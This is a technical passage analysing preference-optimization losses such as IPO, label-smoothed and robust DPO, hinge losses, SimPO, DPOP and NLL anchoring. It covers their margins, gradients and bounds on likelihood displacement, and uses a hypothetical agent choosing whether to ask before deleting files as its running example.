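With a target margin of 5 nats, IPO's loss is zero if the chosen response gains 5 nats and the rejected one stays where it was. It is also zero if the chosen response loses 20 nats and the rejected one loses 25, which makes the chosen response about 500 million times less likely than before. The gradient is zero in both cases, so the loss does not push the model from the worse outcome to the better one.

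A pair's loss is no higher than at the start if

$$\Big(\Delta-\frac{1}{2\tau}\Big)^2\le\Big(\frac{1}{2\tau}\Big)^2\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad 0\le\Delta\le\frac1\tau$$

The margin therefore stays between zero and twice the target, which is 10 nats here. This means the change in the rejected log-probability is between 0 and 10 nats lower than the change in the chosen one. The bound doesn't limit how far the chosen log-probability can fall. It could fall by 1,000 nats if the rejected one fell by 1,005.

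The guarantee also applies only to a pair whose own loss has not risen, but developers usually monitor the average loss. If the average over 1,000 pairs is at or below its starting value of 25, one pair can still be as far as 158 nats from its target, since $5\sqrt{1000}\approx158$.

Still, IPO's finite target removes one cause of the damage. Raising the chosen response's probability can't achieve DPO's infinite target margin, but in the disk example it could achieve IPO's margin of 5 nats without lowering the rejected response's probability.

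Training may lower the rejected response's probability anyway. Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer*, the documentation for a widely used implementation, notes that DPO usually widens the margin by making rejected responses less likely rather than chosen ones more likely. A change of five nats can also do harm if it is concentrated on one token. In the earlier example with three possible actions, lowering the log-probability of wiping the database by only about 1.6 nats made asking first noticeably less likely.

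### The gradient has no such bound

Differentiating the loss gives

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}}=-2\Big(\frac{1}{2\tau}-\Delta\Big)\nabla_\theta\Delta$$

Below the target, gradient descent pushes the chosen response's probability up and the rejected one's down, as in DPO. Above the target, the push reverses. The next table gives the weight on this push as a multiple of its starting value, again for β = τ = 0.1.

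| Margin Δ | DPO | IPO |
|---|---|---|
| 0 nats | 1.00 | 1 |
| 5 nats | 0.76 | 0 |
| 10 nats | 0.54 | −1 |
| 20 nats | 0.24 | −3 |
| 50 nats | 0.01 | −9 |

Unlike DPO's weight, IPO's weight grows without limit as the margin moves further past the target. The update then shrinks the margin by lowering the probability of the chosen response and raising that of the rejected one.

A pair's margin can overshoot IPO's target because one training step was too large or because training on other pairs widened it. For example, hundreds of pairs that teach an agent to ask before deleting things could easily widen the margin in the disk example to 30 nats. IPO would then push the margin down five times as hard as it initially pushed it up, making the agent less likely to ask and more likely to wipe the database. The database response would still be far too improbable to appear, so the more serious harm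 is that IPO makes a good response less likely.

Until a pair's margin reaches the target, IPO's gradient on that pair differs from DPO's in size but not in direction. With one pair and very small steps of plain gradient descent, both losses move the parameters along $\nabla_\theta\Delta$, so they follow the same path. IPO stops when the margin reaches 1/(2τ), and DPO continues. For a single pair, IPO is therefore equivalent to stopping DPO early, and it prevents only the damage that DPO would do after that point. With many pairs, the paths differ because the two losses weight the pairs differently.

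Razin and colleagues confirmed in experiments with one-token responses that likelihood displacement can happen before IPO reaches its target margin. They repeated their DPO runs with IPO at τ = 0.01, which sets a target of 50 nats, and recorded the largest fall in the chosen token's probability at any point during 100 steps.

| Model | Chosen over rejected | Probability of the chosen token | Some tokens that gained |
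|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | "Yes" over "No" | 0.89 → 0.74 | "Certainly" |
| OLMo-1B | "No" over "Never" | 0.88 → 0.01 | "Yes", "Sure" |
| Gemma-2B | "Yes" over "No" | 0.07 → 0.06 | "Yeah", "Perhaps" |
| Gemma-2B | "No" over "Never" | 0.62 → 0.59 | "Yeah", "Sure" |
| Llama-3-8B | "Yes" over "No" | 0.99 → 0.95 | variants of "Yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | "Sure" over "Yes" | 0.91 → 0.66 | "Maybe", "Perhaps" |

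Training OLMo-1B with IPO to prefer "No" over "Never" made "No" very unlikely and "Yes" more likely, as DPO had. Most of the other drops in probability were smaller than under DPO, but this isn't good evidence that IPO itself causes smaller drops. Razin and colleagues used a learning rate ten times lower for IPO because higher rates made training unstable.

The target was also hard to reach. A preferred token with a probability of 0.99 can gain only 0.01 nats of log-probability, so nearly all of a 50-nat margin has to come from lowering the rejected token's log-probability. When Razin and colleagues tried larger values of τ, which set smaller targets, the log-probabilities hardly changed during training. Small targets may therefore prevent displacement mainly because they keep the model from learning.

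None of these rejected tokens was far off-policy either, because Razin and colleagues had fine-tuned the models on randomly assigned answers, including "No" and "Never", before the preference training.

### What handwritten pairs do to the derivation

In Azar and colleagues' derivation, 1/(2τ) is the target for each individual comparison, and the optimal margin comes only from averaging over many overlapping comparisons. In the example where a beats b and c, and b beats c, every pair has a target of 5 nats at τ = 0.1, but IPO's solution has a margin of 3.3 nats between a and b and 6.7 nats between a and c.

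The averaging works if both responses in a pair are independent draws from μ. A dataset that always pairs an ordinary response with a disastrous one written by hand breaks this assumption, because the two come from different sources. If a disastrous response appears in only one pair, there are also no other comparisons to average over, so a sufficiently flexible model fits the 5-nat target margin for that pair. The squared loss still has a minimum, but that minimum may not match the optimum of the objective that motivated the loss.

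The squared loss also gives the pair more influence than it would have in ΨPO. In ΨPO, $y$ is sampled from the policy, so a response with a probability of e⁻³⁰⁰ contributes practically nothing, and ruling it out completely would add only about e⁻³⁰⁰ to the Kullback–Leibler penalty. The squared loss instead weights each pair by how often it appears in the dataset. This wouldn't matter if the model could fit every pair exactly, but in real training, fitting a pair about something the model never does can worsen the fit on pairs about what it usually does.

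Azar and colleagues also assume that μ can produce exactly the same responses as the reference model. A language model gives some probability to every text, so the database response technically meets this condition. The condition is a problem for ordinary responses that the model often writes but the dataset omits. In an appendix, they show that if μ covers only two of three actions, infinitely many policies minimize the loss, because the loss fixes only the ratio between the probabilities of those two actions.

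Take the earlier agent that asks first with probability 0.29, deletes the logs without asking with probability 0.70 and wipes the database with probability 0.01. If the only pair prefers asking to wiping, a 5-nat target multiplies the ratio between them from 29 to about 4,300. Both of these policies then have zero loss:

| Action | Safer policy | Less safe policy |
|---|---|---|
| Ask first | 0.99 | 0.01 |
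| Delete logs without asking | 0.0098 | 0.989998 |
| Wipe the database | 0.0002 | 0.000002 |

The second policy has moved far from the reference model in the wrong direction, but IPO's loss doesn't reflect this. For this kind of data, IPO regularizes only the margin between the two responses in each pair towards the reference model, although Azar and colleagues write that it always regularizes its solution towards the reference model.

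Adding comparisons between ordinary responses would help, but the mix matters. Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, study how IPO's solution depends on μ when both responses are independent draws from it and it covers every response. For response $i$, the solution satisfies

$$\log\frac{\pi^*_i}{\pi_{\text{ref},i}}=\frac1\tau\sum_j\mu_j\,p(i\succ j)+\text{constant}$$

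Suppose 80% of raters prefer asking first to deleting without asking, and everyone prefers either to wiping the database. If a fraction $q$ of the sampled responses wipe the database, the formula gives a margin between asking and deleting of 3(1 − q) nats at τ = 0.1. The margin shrinks as $q$ grows because asking and deleting both always beat wiping the database, so comparisons with it don't help to tell them apart. The margin is 3 nats if no responses wipe the database, 1.5 nats if half do and 0.3 nats if 90% do.

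The responses keep their order in this example. Chen, He and colleagues prove that this always happens when preferences follow a consistent ranking and are stronger between responses further apart in it, as under the Bradley–Terry model. They assume a uniform reference model, so in general the result concerns changes relative to the reference model. They also construct cases where preferences follow a consistent ranking but don't strengthen with distance in this way, and there the choice of μ can put the best response in any position except last.

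They also examine repeating IPO with the latest policy as the new reference model. Because the target is relative to the reference model, each round allows another 5 nats. They prove that under this procedure, if preferences follow a strict form of the ranking above, the policy eventually gives all its probability to the top response. They then simulate repeated updates on preferences derived from human ratings in NVIDIA's HelpSteer dataset, with four responses per prompt. The policies become nearly deterministic as the updates get stronger or rely more on the latest policy as the reference. These simulations apply the formula directly and do not train language models.

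### One target for every pair

IPO's target is a change from the reference model, so it takes no account of which response was likelier to begin with. Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, work out the consequence. At zero IPO loss,

$$\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)}=\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}+\frac{1}{2\tau}$$

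If the reference model favors the rejected response by more than 1/(2τ), the trained policy still favors it when the loss reaches zero.

This isn't a problem for the database response, because the chosen response starts 260 nats ahead of it and finishes 265 ahead. But suppose that in another pair, the rejected response deletes the logs without asking. The reference model gives it −30 nats and gives the same chosen response −40. Asking then starts 10 nats behind and finishes 5 behind, so the policy is still about 150 times more likely to write the rejected text. IPO adds the same 5 nats to both margins, although the first pair needed no correction and the second, which describes the agent's real habit, needed 10 nats to make the two responses equally likely.

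Preference-tuned models often give the rejected response a higher probability than the preferred one. Chen, Malladi and colleagues tested models such as Llama 2 7B Chat and Zephyr 7B DPO on several standard datasets, and most ranked the preferred response higher in fewer than 60% of pairs. DPO has no target margin at which to stop, but in a run with Pythia 2.8B it had corrected fewer than 10% of the initially wrong rankings by the time the validation loss was lowest. Chen and colleagues don't treat ranking accuracy as a measure of a model's quality. Summing log-probabilities also puts longer responses at a disadvantage.

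Two suggested alternatives are a larger target and a separate target for each pair, based on the reference model's log-ratio. Separate targets suit far off-policy data better. For example, a rule that the chosen response should end training at least 5 nats ahead of the rejected one would require a gain of 15 nats on the pair about deleting logs and no gain on the pair about wiping the database.

Rho (2025), in *Margin Adaptive DPO*, also objects to the uniform target, but on the grounds that some preferences are much stronger than others. IPO aims for τΔ = 1/2 on every pair. In DPO's terms, that margin is right when 62% of raters prefer the chosen response, but far more than 62% would prefer asking a question to destroying a database. Rho accepts that a low target prevents overfitting on obvious pairs but considers it too conservative for more informative ones. Rho instead estimates the strength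 of each preference with a separate reward model, then strengthens DPO's training signal on subtle pairs and weakens it on obvious ones.

A low target margin helps when the rejected response is far off-policy. The model is already unlikely to produce that response, so a margin that reflects how bad it is would add little.

### Five nats per response or per token

The effect of IPO's target depends on whether an implementation sums or averages the token log-probabilities. Azar and colleagues' formula uses the probability of the whole response, which corresponds to a sum. But according to an earlier version of the documentation for Hugging Face's TRL library, its IPO loss averages log-likelihoods over the response, while its DPO loss sums them. The newer page for TRL's DPO Trainer lists IPO as an option without mentioning length, though the documentation for another TRL trainer also describes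 the loss as length-normalized. Code published by the AI chip maker Cerebras computes the squared distance to 1/(2β) using whatever log-probabilities it receives, with a default β of 0.1.

With β standing in for τ, a value of 0.1 gives a target of 5 whether the implementation sums or averages log-probabilities, but averaging makes the unit nats per token. In the disk example, the chosen response can gain at most 1 nat per token. To reach the target, the 60-token rejected response must fall by at least 4 nats per token, or 240 nats in total, from −300 to −540. If the chosen response doesn't change, the rejected one must fall by 300 nats.

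A τ that sets a total target of 5 nats when log-probabilities are summed over tokens can therefore require a drop of hundreds of nats when they are averaged, almost all of it in the rejected response's log-probability. A developer who averages would need a target of 0.1 nats per token to keep the total near 5 nats for responses of about 50 tokens, which means setting τ to 5 instead of 0.1.

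## Do label smoothing and hinge losses stop the push in time?

Label smoothing and hinge losses also stop widening the margin at a finite point, though later than IPO at the settings used here. Like IPO, they limit only the margin, so the chosen response can still lose probability. Most versions also start from a margin of zero on every pair, however improbable the rejected response already is. The original hinge loss instead compares the two log-probabilities directly, so it gives no push on a pair like the one about wiping the database.

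### Label smoothing

Label smoothing trains a classifier as if a small share of its labels were wrong. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, credit the version for DPO to a 2023 note by Eric Mitchell, one of DPO's authors. Conservative DPO (cDPO) assumes that each label is wrong with probability ε, and mixes the DPO loss for the pair as labeled with the DPO loss for the same pair reversed:

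$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cDPO}}=-(1-\varepsilon)\log\sigma(\beta\Delta)-\varepsilon\log\sigma(-\beta\Delta)=\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}+\varepsilon\beta\Delta$$

The right-hand side follows from the identity $\log(1+e^{z})=z+\log(1+e^{-z})$. It is DPO's loss plus a fixed charge of εβ for every nat of margin. Each extra nat lowers DPO's own loss by less than the one before, so eventually the charge outweighs the gain. The gradient is

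$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\text{cDPO}}=-\beta\big[(1-\varepsilon)-\sigma(\beta\Delta)\big]\nabla_\theta\Delta$$

and it vanishes when σ(βΔ) = 1 − ε, which gives the stopping point

$$\Delta^*=\frac{1}{\beta}\ln\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}$$

With β = 0.1, the margin stops at 8.5 nats for ε = 0.3, 22 nats for ε = 0.1 and 46 nats for ε = 0.01. In the disk example with ε = 0.1, the loss falls from 0.693 at the start to 0.325 at 22 nats and rises beyond that.

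The bracket always lies between 1 − ε and −ε, so the weight never exceeds β in either direction. This is an advantage over IPO, which pushes back with five times its starting weight at a margin of 30 nats. At that margin cDPO pushes back with about an eighth of its starting weight, and at any margin with at most a quarter.

On average, cDPO does what plain DPO would do if a developer flipped a random fraction ε of the labels. In the disk example, the developer would mark wiping the database as better than asking about the logs one time in ten. At a margin of 22 nats, the updates from flipped labels exactly balance the normal ones.

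### Correcting for wrong labels is a different aim

Chowdhury and colleagues object that cDPO is biased when labels are noisy, because the data already contain flipped pairs and smoothing adds more. A formula in *Enhancing Language Model Alignment* (Huang, Sharma and Mao, 2024) gives the size of the effect. If a fraction $q$ of labels favor the chosen response, the smoothed loss is lowest when σ(βΔ) equals $q+\varepsilon-2q\varepsilon$. With $q=0.9$ and ε = 0.1, σ(βΔ) is 0.82, which corresponds to a margin of 15 nats, whereas DPO without smoothing would settle at 22.

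Chowdhury and colleagues instead propose robust DPO (rDPO), which subtracts the reversed loss and rescales the result:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rDPO}}=\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\Delta)-\varepsilon\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(-\Delta)}{1-2\varepsilon}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\Delta)-\frac{\varepsilon}{1-2\varepsilon}\,\beta\Delta$$

When a fraction ε of the labels are wrong, this loss equals, on average, DPO's loss on the correct labels. But the charge for extra margin has become a bonus. The weight on the pair is

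$$\beta\Big[\sigma(-\beta\Delta)+\frac{\varepsilon}{1-2\varepsilon}\Big]$$

As the margin grows, the first term fades but the second doesn't, so rDPO's weight tends to βε/(1 − 2ε). With β = ε = 0.1, that is 0.0125, a quarter of DPO's starting weight. At a margin of 50 nats, rDPO's weight is about 20 times DPO's. For a pair that always carries the same label, rDPO's loss has no minimum.

rDPO's bonus makes sense for noisy data because it offsets pairs with flipped labels, which push the other way. But nobody would label wiping the database as the better response by mistake. That pair has no flipped copies to offset, so rDPO keeps pushing the rejected response down.

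In Chowdhury and colleagues' experiments, rDPO did better than cDPO. They trained GPT-2 Large to write positive movie reviews after flipping 40% of the labels. After 1,000 steps, the mean reward was 0.99 with rDPO, 0.90 with a hinge loss, 0.88 with DPO, 0.83 with cDPO and 0.82 with IPO. For Llama 2 7B trained on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, they report a 51% improvement in win rate over the starting model with rDPO, 46% with DPO and 39% with cDPO at ε = 0.1.

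The movie-review results match the formula's prediction. If labels would otherwise be unanimous, flipping 40% of them leaves DPO with a best margin of 4.1 nats at β = 0.1. Adding smoothing with ε = 0.4 reduces that to 0.8 nats, so cDPO has very little left to learn. These results are a reason not to use cDPO against heavy label noise, but a developer can't learn much from them about the disk example. Both reviews in each pair came from a fine-tuned GPT-2 model, so the rejected ones weren't far off-policy, and the comparison measured rewards and win rates, not the log-probabilities of the chosen responses.

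Research on label noise generally measures success differently. In *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, Im and Li (2025) prove that DPO, IPO and hinge losses can tolerate many flipped labels when the preferences are easy to tell apart and there is enough data. They count a new pair as correct whenever its margin is positive. By that standard, a policy gets the disk example right even if the chosen response loses 20 nats, as long as the rejected one loses more.

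If ε were an estimate of label noise, it should be zero for a catastrophic action, because the label is certain. Huang and colleagues derive the amount of smoothing that gives the most accurate gradient when labels are random, and it falls to zero when the label is certain. They also propose a method that adjusts ε during training based on how often labels disagree with the model's predictions at each level of confidence. Where the model is confident and the labels agree, ε shrinks and the stopping point moves farther out, so the method would weaken the cap on the pairs where a developer worried about far off-policy responses would want it.

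Even the stopping point doesn't come from the noise model itself. Chowdhury and colleagues start from the exact probability of seeing a label when some labels are flipped, which gives the loss

$$-\log\big[(1-\varepsilon)\,\sigma(\beta\Delta)+\varepsilon\,\sigma(-\beta\Delta)\big]$$

For a pair with only one label, this loss keeps falling as the margin grows, as DPO's does. cDPO's loss is an upper bound on it, and only that bound has a minimum.

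For handwritten catastrophic pairs, it is better to use ε to set the margin at which the push stops. A developer can pick the largest useful margin, Δ*, and set ε = 1/(1 + e^{βΔ*}). The value of ε can also differ between pairs, so a developer could smooth the handwritten pairs heavily and leave the ordinary ones unsmoothed.

### Hinge losses with and without a reference model

A hinge loss falls in a straight line until the margin reaches a threshold and is zero from there on. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization*, apply it to the same margin that DPO uses:

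$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{hinge}}=\max(0,\;1-\beta\Delta)$$

The hinge loss gives a pair a weight of β until its margin Δ reaches 1/β, and zero after that. With β = 0.1, the weight stays at 0.1, twice DPO's starting weight, until the margin reaches 10 nats. If training on other pairs widens the margin further, the hinge loss doesn't reduce it, whereas IPO and cDPO can. Liu and colleagues mostly used a coefficient of 0.05, which puts the threshold at 20 nats. Hugging Face offers this version as the "hinge" option in TRL's DPO trainer.

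The earlier loss that they modified has no reference model. Zhao, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *SLiC-HF*, use the raw log-probabilities, with a required gap δ:

$$\max\big(0,\;\delta-\log\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)+\log\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)\big)$$

They add a supervised term that trains the model on a reference text, and set δ to 1 nat in their experiments. In the disk example, the chosen response starts 260 nats ahead of the rejected database response, so the raw hinge term is zero before training begins and doesn't push the database response down. In the other pair, the rejected response deletes the logs without asking, which is the agent's actual habit. There the chosen response starts 10 nats behind, and the hinge pushes until it is 1 nat ahead.

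A pair with no gradient teaches the model nothing, so in the disk example the raw hinge is equivalent to deleting the pair. The pair wouldn't make the agent more careful with destructive commands in general, as a developer might have hoped. The hinge term would also provide no gradient if the chosen response lost 250 nats and the rejected one stayed where it was. Only the supervised term could prevent that decline, and Liu and colleagues removed it from their own runs because it didn't significantly improve their results.

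Raw log-probabilities also depend on length. A bare command that wipes the database might have only six tokens. At −5 nats per token, its log-probability would be −30 nats, higher than the 40-token chosen response's −40. The raw hinge would then push the command down, even though its tokens are as improbable under the model as those in the longer version.

### A required margin can make the push last longer

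The word "margin" also appears in losses that don't cap anything. SimPO (simple preference optimization) is one of these. According to *CPO Trainer*, a page of the TRL documentation, it adds a reward margin and allows for length normalization. The reward margin is a constant γ that the loss subtracts before applying the logistic function. In DPO, the same change would give

$$-\log\sigma(\beta\Delta-\gamma)$$

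This moves DPO's curve to the right by γ/β nats. With β = 0.1 and γ = 1, the weight at a margin of 20 nats is 0.027, which plain DPO reaches at 10 nats. The push still never ends. A hinge loss is zero beyond its threshold, so the threshold is both a required margin and a cap, but γ in a logistic loss only sets how large the margin must be before the push fades.

Requiring a larger margin for a worse rejected response would be counterproductive when that response is far off-policy, because the pair about wiping the database would get the strongest and longest push in the dataset.

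SimPO itself may still push fairly weakly on that pair, but for a different reason. It has no reference model and compares average log-probabilities per token, so the chosen response starts 4 nats per token ahead. With a coefficient of 2 and γ = 1, for example, the logistic factor in its gradient starts at 0.0009, compared with 0.73 for a pair with equal averages.

### Stopping points compared

The table gives the stopping points for β = τ = ε = 0.1 and the weight on $\nabla_\theta\Delta$ at three margins. A negative weight narrows the margin. To put IPO on the same scale, the table uses the earlier IPO loss multiplied by τ², which is $(\tau\Delta-\tfrac12)^2$.

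| Loss | Stopping point | In nats | Weight at 0 nats | At 20 nats | At 50 nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPO | 1/(2τ) | 5 | 0.100 | −0.300 | −0.900 |
| Hinge relative to the reference model | 1/β | 10 | 0.100 | 0 | 0 |
| cDPO | ln((1 − ε)/ε)/β | 22 | 0.040 | 0.002 | −0.009 |
| DPO | none | none | 0.050 | 0.012 | 0.0007 |
| rDPO | none | none | 0.063 | 0.024 | 0.013 |

The order of the first three depends on the settings. cDPO would stop at 10 nats with ε = 0.27. With ε = 0.38 it would stop at 5 nats, but its starting weight would be only 0.012. Papers also scale the losses differently. The scaling-laws paper by Rafailov and colleagues writes IPO as (βΔ − 1)², which doubles IPO's target to 10 nats.

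Whether any of these losses stops the push in time depends on where the damage happens. The hinge stops before the range of roughly 14 to 46 nats where Zhang and colleagues found the damage, and cDPO stops inside it. But damage can also happen well before any of these caps. In the earlier example with three possible actions, a change of 1.6 nats was enough. A cap also changes nothing in a run that ends before the margin reaches it, except that the hinge's constant weight gets the margin to 10 nats sooner.

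### The margin doesn't determine which side moves

Like IPO's target, these caps limit only the difference between the changes in the two responses' log-probabilities. When cDPO stops at a difference of 22 nats in the disk example, the chosen response's log-probability may have risen by 10 nats or fallen by 100. *C2-DPO* (2025) makes a similar point about several DPO-style losses, under which the probabilities of both responses can fall, even to zero.

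Rafailov and colleagues tested this for the hinge relative to the reference model in a toy version of language modeling, where a small recurrent network chose one of three actions at each of three steps. They fine-tuned the network on three action sequences, then trained it on a single pair made from two of them, using DPO, IPO or the hinge, with β at 0.01, 0.1 and 0.5. In the IPO and hinge runs, the sequences in the training data could lose much of their probability to a few sequences the network had never seen. The runs were noisy, and repeated DPO runs produced different policies, as one would expect if many policies fit the loss equally well.

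The network had just learned to produce the rejected sequence in this test, so the sequence was on-policy rather than far off-policy. The test still shows that a hinge cap doesn't keep probability on the chosen response. In the same paper's larger summarization experiments, some loss of probability on chosen responses went along with better summaries, but beyond a certain point quality fell.

Zhao and colleagues trained a T5 model to summarize Reddit posts. Training converged when both summaries in each pair came from the model itself. When they used human comparisons of other models' summaries, the hinge loss fell as expected, but the model's summaries kept getting longer, even with both a cap and a supervised term in place. Zhao and colleagues suspect that the unfamiliar summaries were the cause. They could still get a good model by picking the right checkpoint, whose summaries beat the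 human-written ones 83% of the time according to a ranking model. The best version trained on the model's own summaries reached 86%, but the same ranking model had chosen its training pairs, which may have raised its score.

These were ordinary summaries. Language models often give the rejected response a higher probability than the chosen one, so the raw hinge was probably still active on many of the pairs. The result therefore doesn't contradict the prediction that the raw hinge doesn't push down a response as improbable as wiping the database.

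A loss can instead cap only the rejected side of the margin, as *PrefPI* (Rho, Kim and colleagues, 2026) did in training robots. Its baseline was a form of DPO in which a lower prediction error on a movement plays the role of a higher log-probability. Training with this baseline was unstable because the policy could lower the loss by getting worse at the rejected movements without getting better at the preferred ones. A cap on the total margin would still have allowed this, since the rejected side could have supplied all of it. *PrefPI* capped how much the rejected side could contribute and penalized any further increase in its error. Once the rejected side reached its cap, the policy could lower the loss further only by improving on the preferred movements. *PrefPI* reports much more stable training, though it made other changes at the same time.

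## How far can the chosen response fall when the loss anchors it?

The losses so far limit only the margin, so the chosen response can lose any amount of probability as long as the rejected one loses more. An anchor is a term that penalizes a fall in the chosen response's own log-probability. DPO-Positive (DPOP) puts the anchor inside DPO's logistic function, which limits the chosen response's fall to a small fraction of the rejected one's. Other methods add the chosen response's negative log-likelihood (NLL) to the loss, which limits the average fall to a fixed number of nats. Both limits apply only to the exact text of the chosen response, so other good responses can still lose probability.

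### Inside and outside the logistic function

Let Δ⁺ be the change in the chosen response's log-probability since the reference model and Δ⁻ the change in the rejected one's, so that the margin is Δ = Δ⁺ − Δ⁻. Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking DPO*, credit DPOP to a 2024 paper by Arka Pal and colleagues. In this notation, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPOP}}=-\log\sigma\Big(\beta\big[\Delta-\lambda\max(0,\,-\Delta^+)\big]\Big)$$

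While the chosen response is at or above its reference probability, the penalty is zero and the loss is the same as DPO's. Below that level, the expression in square brackets becomes (1 + λ)Δ⁺ − Δ⁻. With λ = 50, for example, a one-nat drop in the chosen response's log-probability cancels the effect of a 51-nat drop in the rejected response's.

The other approach adds ordinary fine-tuning on the chosen response to DPO:

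$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO+NLL}}=-\log\sigma(\beta\Delta)-\alpha\log\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)$$

DPOP's penalty is inside the logistic function, so it fades along with the rest of the gradient. With β = 0.1 and λ = 50, when the chosen response has just dipped below its reference probability and the rejected one hasn't moved, DPOP pushes the chosen response up with a weight of 51 × 0.05 = 2.55. If the rejected response's log-probability then falls by 300 nats and the chosen one's by 3, the expression in brackets becomes −153 + 300 = 147, and the upward weight drops to about 0.000002. Training on other pairs could then lower the chosen response further with almost no resistance, until it had lost nearly 6 nats in total and the penalty became strong again. The NLL term is outside the logistic function, so its weight stays at α throughout.

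An upward push doesn't ensure that the chosen response rises, because lowering the rejected response can drag it down through the shared parameters. Let $g^+$ and $g^-$ be the gradients of the two log-probabilities with respect to the model's parameters. If the loss pushes the chosen response up with weight $u$ and the rejected one down with weight $d$, a small step of plain gradient descent on that pair raises the chosen response exactly when

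$$\langle g^+,g^-\rangle<\frac{u}{d}\,\lVert g^+\rVert^2$$

Under DPO, $u$ and $d$ are equal. The CHES score from Razin and colleagues is a simplified version of this comparison that uses hidden embeddings in place of gradients. An anchor raises the ratio $u/d$, so the chosen response can withstand a stronger pull from the rejected one. The table shows the ratio for β = 0.1, λ = 50 and α = 1. The last column is for implementations that average the NLL term over tokens, and it assumes a chosen response of 40 tokens.

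| Margin Δ | DPO | DPOP, chosen response below reference | DPO with summed NLL | DPO with averaged NLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 nats | 1 | 51 | 21 | 1.5 |
| 20 nats | 1 | 51 | 85 | 3.1 |
| 50 nats | 1 | 51 | about 1,500 | 38 |

DPOP's ratio is constant because both weights shrink together, while the NLL term's ratio grows because only the downward push shrinks. The averaged NLL term is weak at the start of training, when DPO's push is strongest. For a chosen response of 400 tokens, its starting ratio would be only 1.05, so a pair that causes displacement under DPO would probably also cause it under this loss, at least early in training.

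### What a falling loss guarantees

For a single pair, DPOP's loss starts at log 2. It is no higher later if and only if the expression in brackets is at least zero. When the chosen response has lost probability, this means

$$-\Delta^+\le\frac{-\Delta^-}{1+\lambda}$$

The chosen response therefore falls by at most 1/(1 + λ) as much as the rejected one. With λ = 50, if the database response falls by 300 nats, from −300 to −600, the chosen response can fall by up to 5.9 nats, which makes it about 360 times less likely. There is no absolute floor, because the chosen response can fall further as the rejected one does. Cho and colleagues likewise point out that DPOP's loss, like DPO's, reaches its lowest value whenever the rejected probability goes to zero and the chosen one stays above zero.

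With the NLL term, the starting loss is log 2 plus α times the chosen response's initial negative log-likelihood. The DPO part can drop by at most log 2, since it can't go below zero. If the total is no higher than at the start, that drop is all that can pay for a worse likelihood, so

$$-\Delta^+\le\frac{\log 2}{\alpha}\approx\frac{0.69}{\alpha}$$

At α = 1, the chosen response's probability can fall by at most half, however far the rejected response falls. If the implementation averages the term over tokens, the bound applies instead to the geometric mean token probability, which can fall from 0.37 to no lower than 0.18 in the disk example. For a 40-token response, that drop lowers the total log-probability by 28 nats, which makes the whole response about a trillion times less likely.

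The next table shows how far the chosen response can fall if the loss ends no higher than it started, for β = 0.1, λ = 50 and α = 1.

| Loss | Rejected falls 10 nats | Rejected falls 100 nats | Rejected falls 300 nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 10 | 100 | 300 |
| DPOP | 0.2 | 2.0 | 5.9 |
| DPO with summed NLL | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| DPO with NLL averaged over 40 tokens | 6.5 | 27.7 | 27.7 |

DPOP is stricter than the summed NLL term until the rejected response has fallen by about 35 nats, and stricter than the averaged NLL term until it has fallen by about 1,400 nats.

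These bounds hold for a single pair whose loss hasn't risen. For a whole dataset, the NLL bound applies to the average fall across pairs. In a dataset of 1,000 pairs, one chosen response could lose 693 nats at α = 1 if the other chosen log-probabilities didn't change, and more if they rose. DPOP has the same weakness to a lesser degree, because its penalty multiplies every lost nat by 51. If the average loss over 1,000 pairs is at its starting value, one chosen response could fall by up to 136 nats more than the table allows. A developer who cares about particular safety pairs should therefore monitor their chosen log-probabilities individually.

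### What the NLL term did in training

The clearest evidence for the NLL term comes from Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*. They sampled many solutions to each training problem from Llama 2 70B Chat and paired those that reached the right answer with those that didn't. They averaged the NLL term over tokens, tried weights from 0.25 to 2 and settled on 1. The table gives accuracy in percent after one round of training on grade-school math (GSM8K), multiple-choice science questions (ARC-Challenge) and competition math (MATH).

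| Training | GSM8K | ARC-Challenge | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6 | 77.8 | 12.5 |
| Fine-tuning on the chosen solutions | 65.2 | 79.8 | 16.8 |
| DPO | 61.8 | 82.8 | 12.4 |
| DPO with the NLL term | 73.1 | 84.8 | 17.7 |

Combining DPO with the NLL term worked better than either alone on all three tasks. On GSM8K, the log-probability of the chosen solutions fell under DPO and rose when the NLL term was added. Fine-tuning alone raised the log-probability of the rejected solutions almost as much as that of the chosen ones, which may explain why it helped less. Fine-tuning on the chosen solutions first and then running plain DPO reached only 60.3% on GSM8K, so the NLL term was needed during preference training itself. Three more rounds of the combined training, each with fresh samples from the latest model, raised accuracy to 81.6%.

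The guarantee probably had little to do with this success. With α = 1, the averaged term would allow the log-probability of a 200-token solution to fall by 139 nats, yet the chosen solutions became more likely. The term's steady upward push on their probability seems to have mattered more than its limit on how far that probability could fall.

Pang and colleagues say it is unclear whether the term is necessary when the responses come from other models. In their data, both solutions in a pair were fairly likely under the policy. In *AIPO*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2024) measured how likely responses from different sources were under Mistral 7B Instruct. The model's own responses had an average log-probability of about −0.27 nats per token, whether chosen or rejected. Responses from other models in UltraFeedback averaged −1.14 if chosen and −1.93 if rejected. The database response, at −5,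 is much less likely than either.

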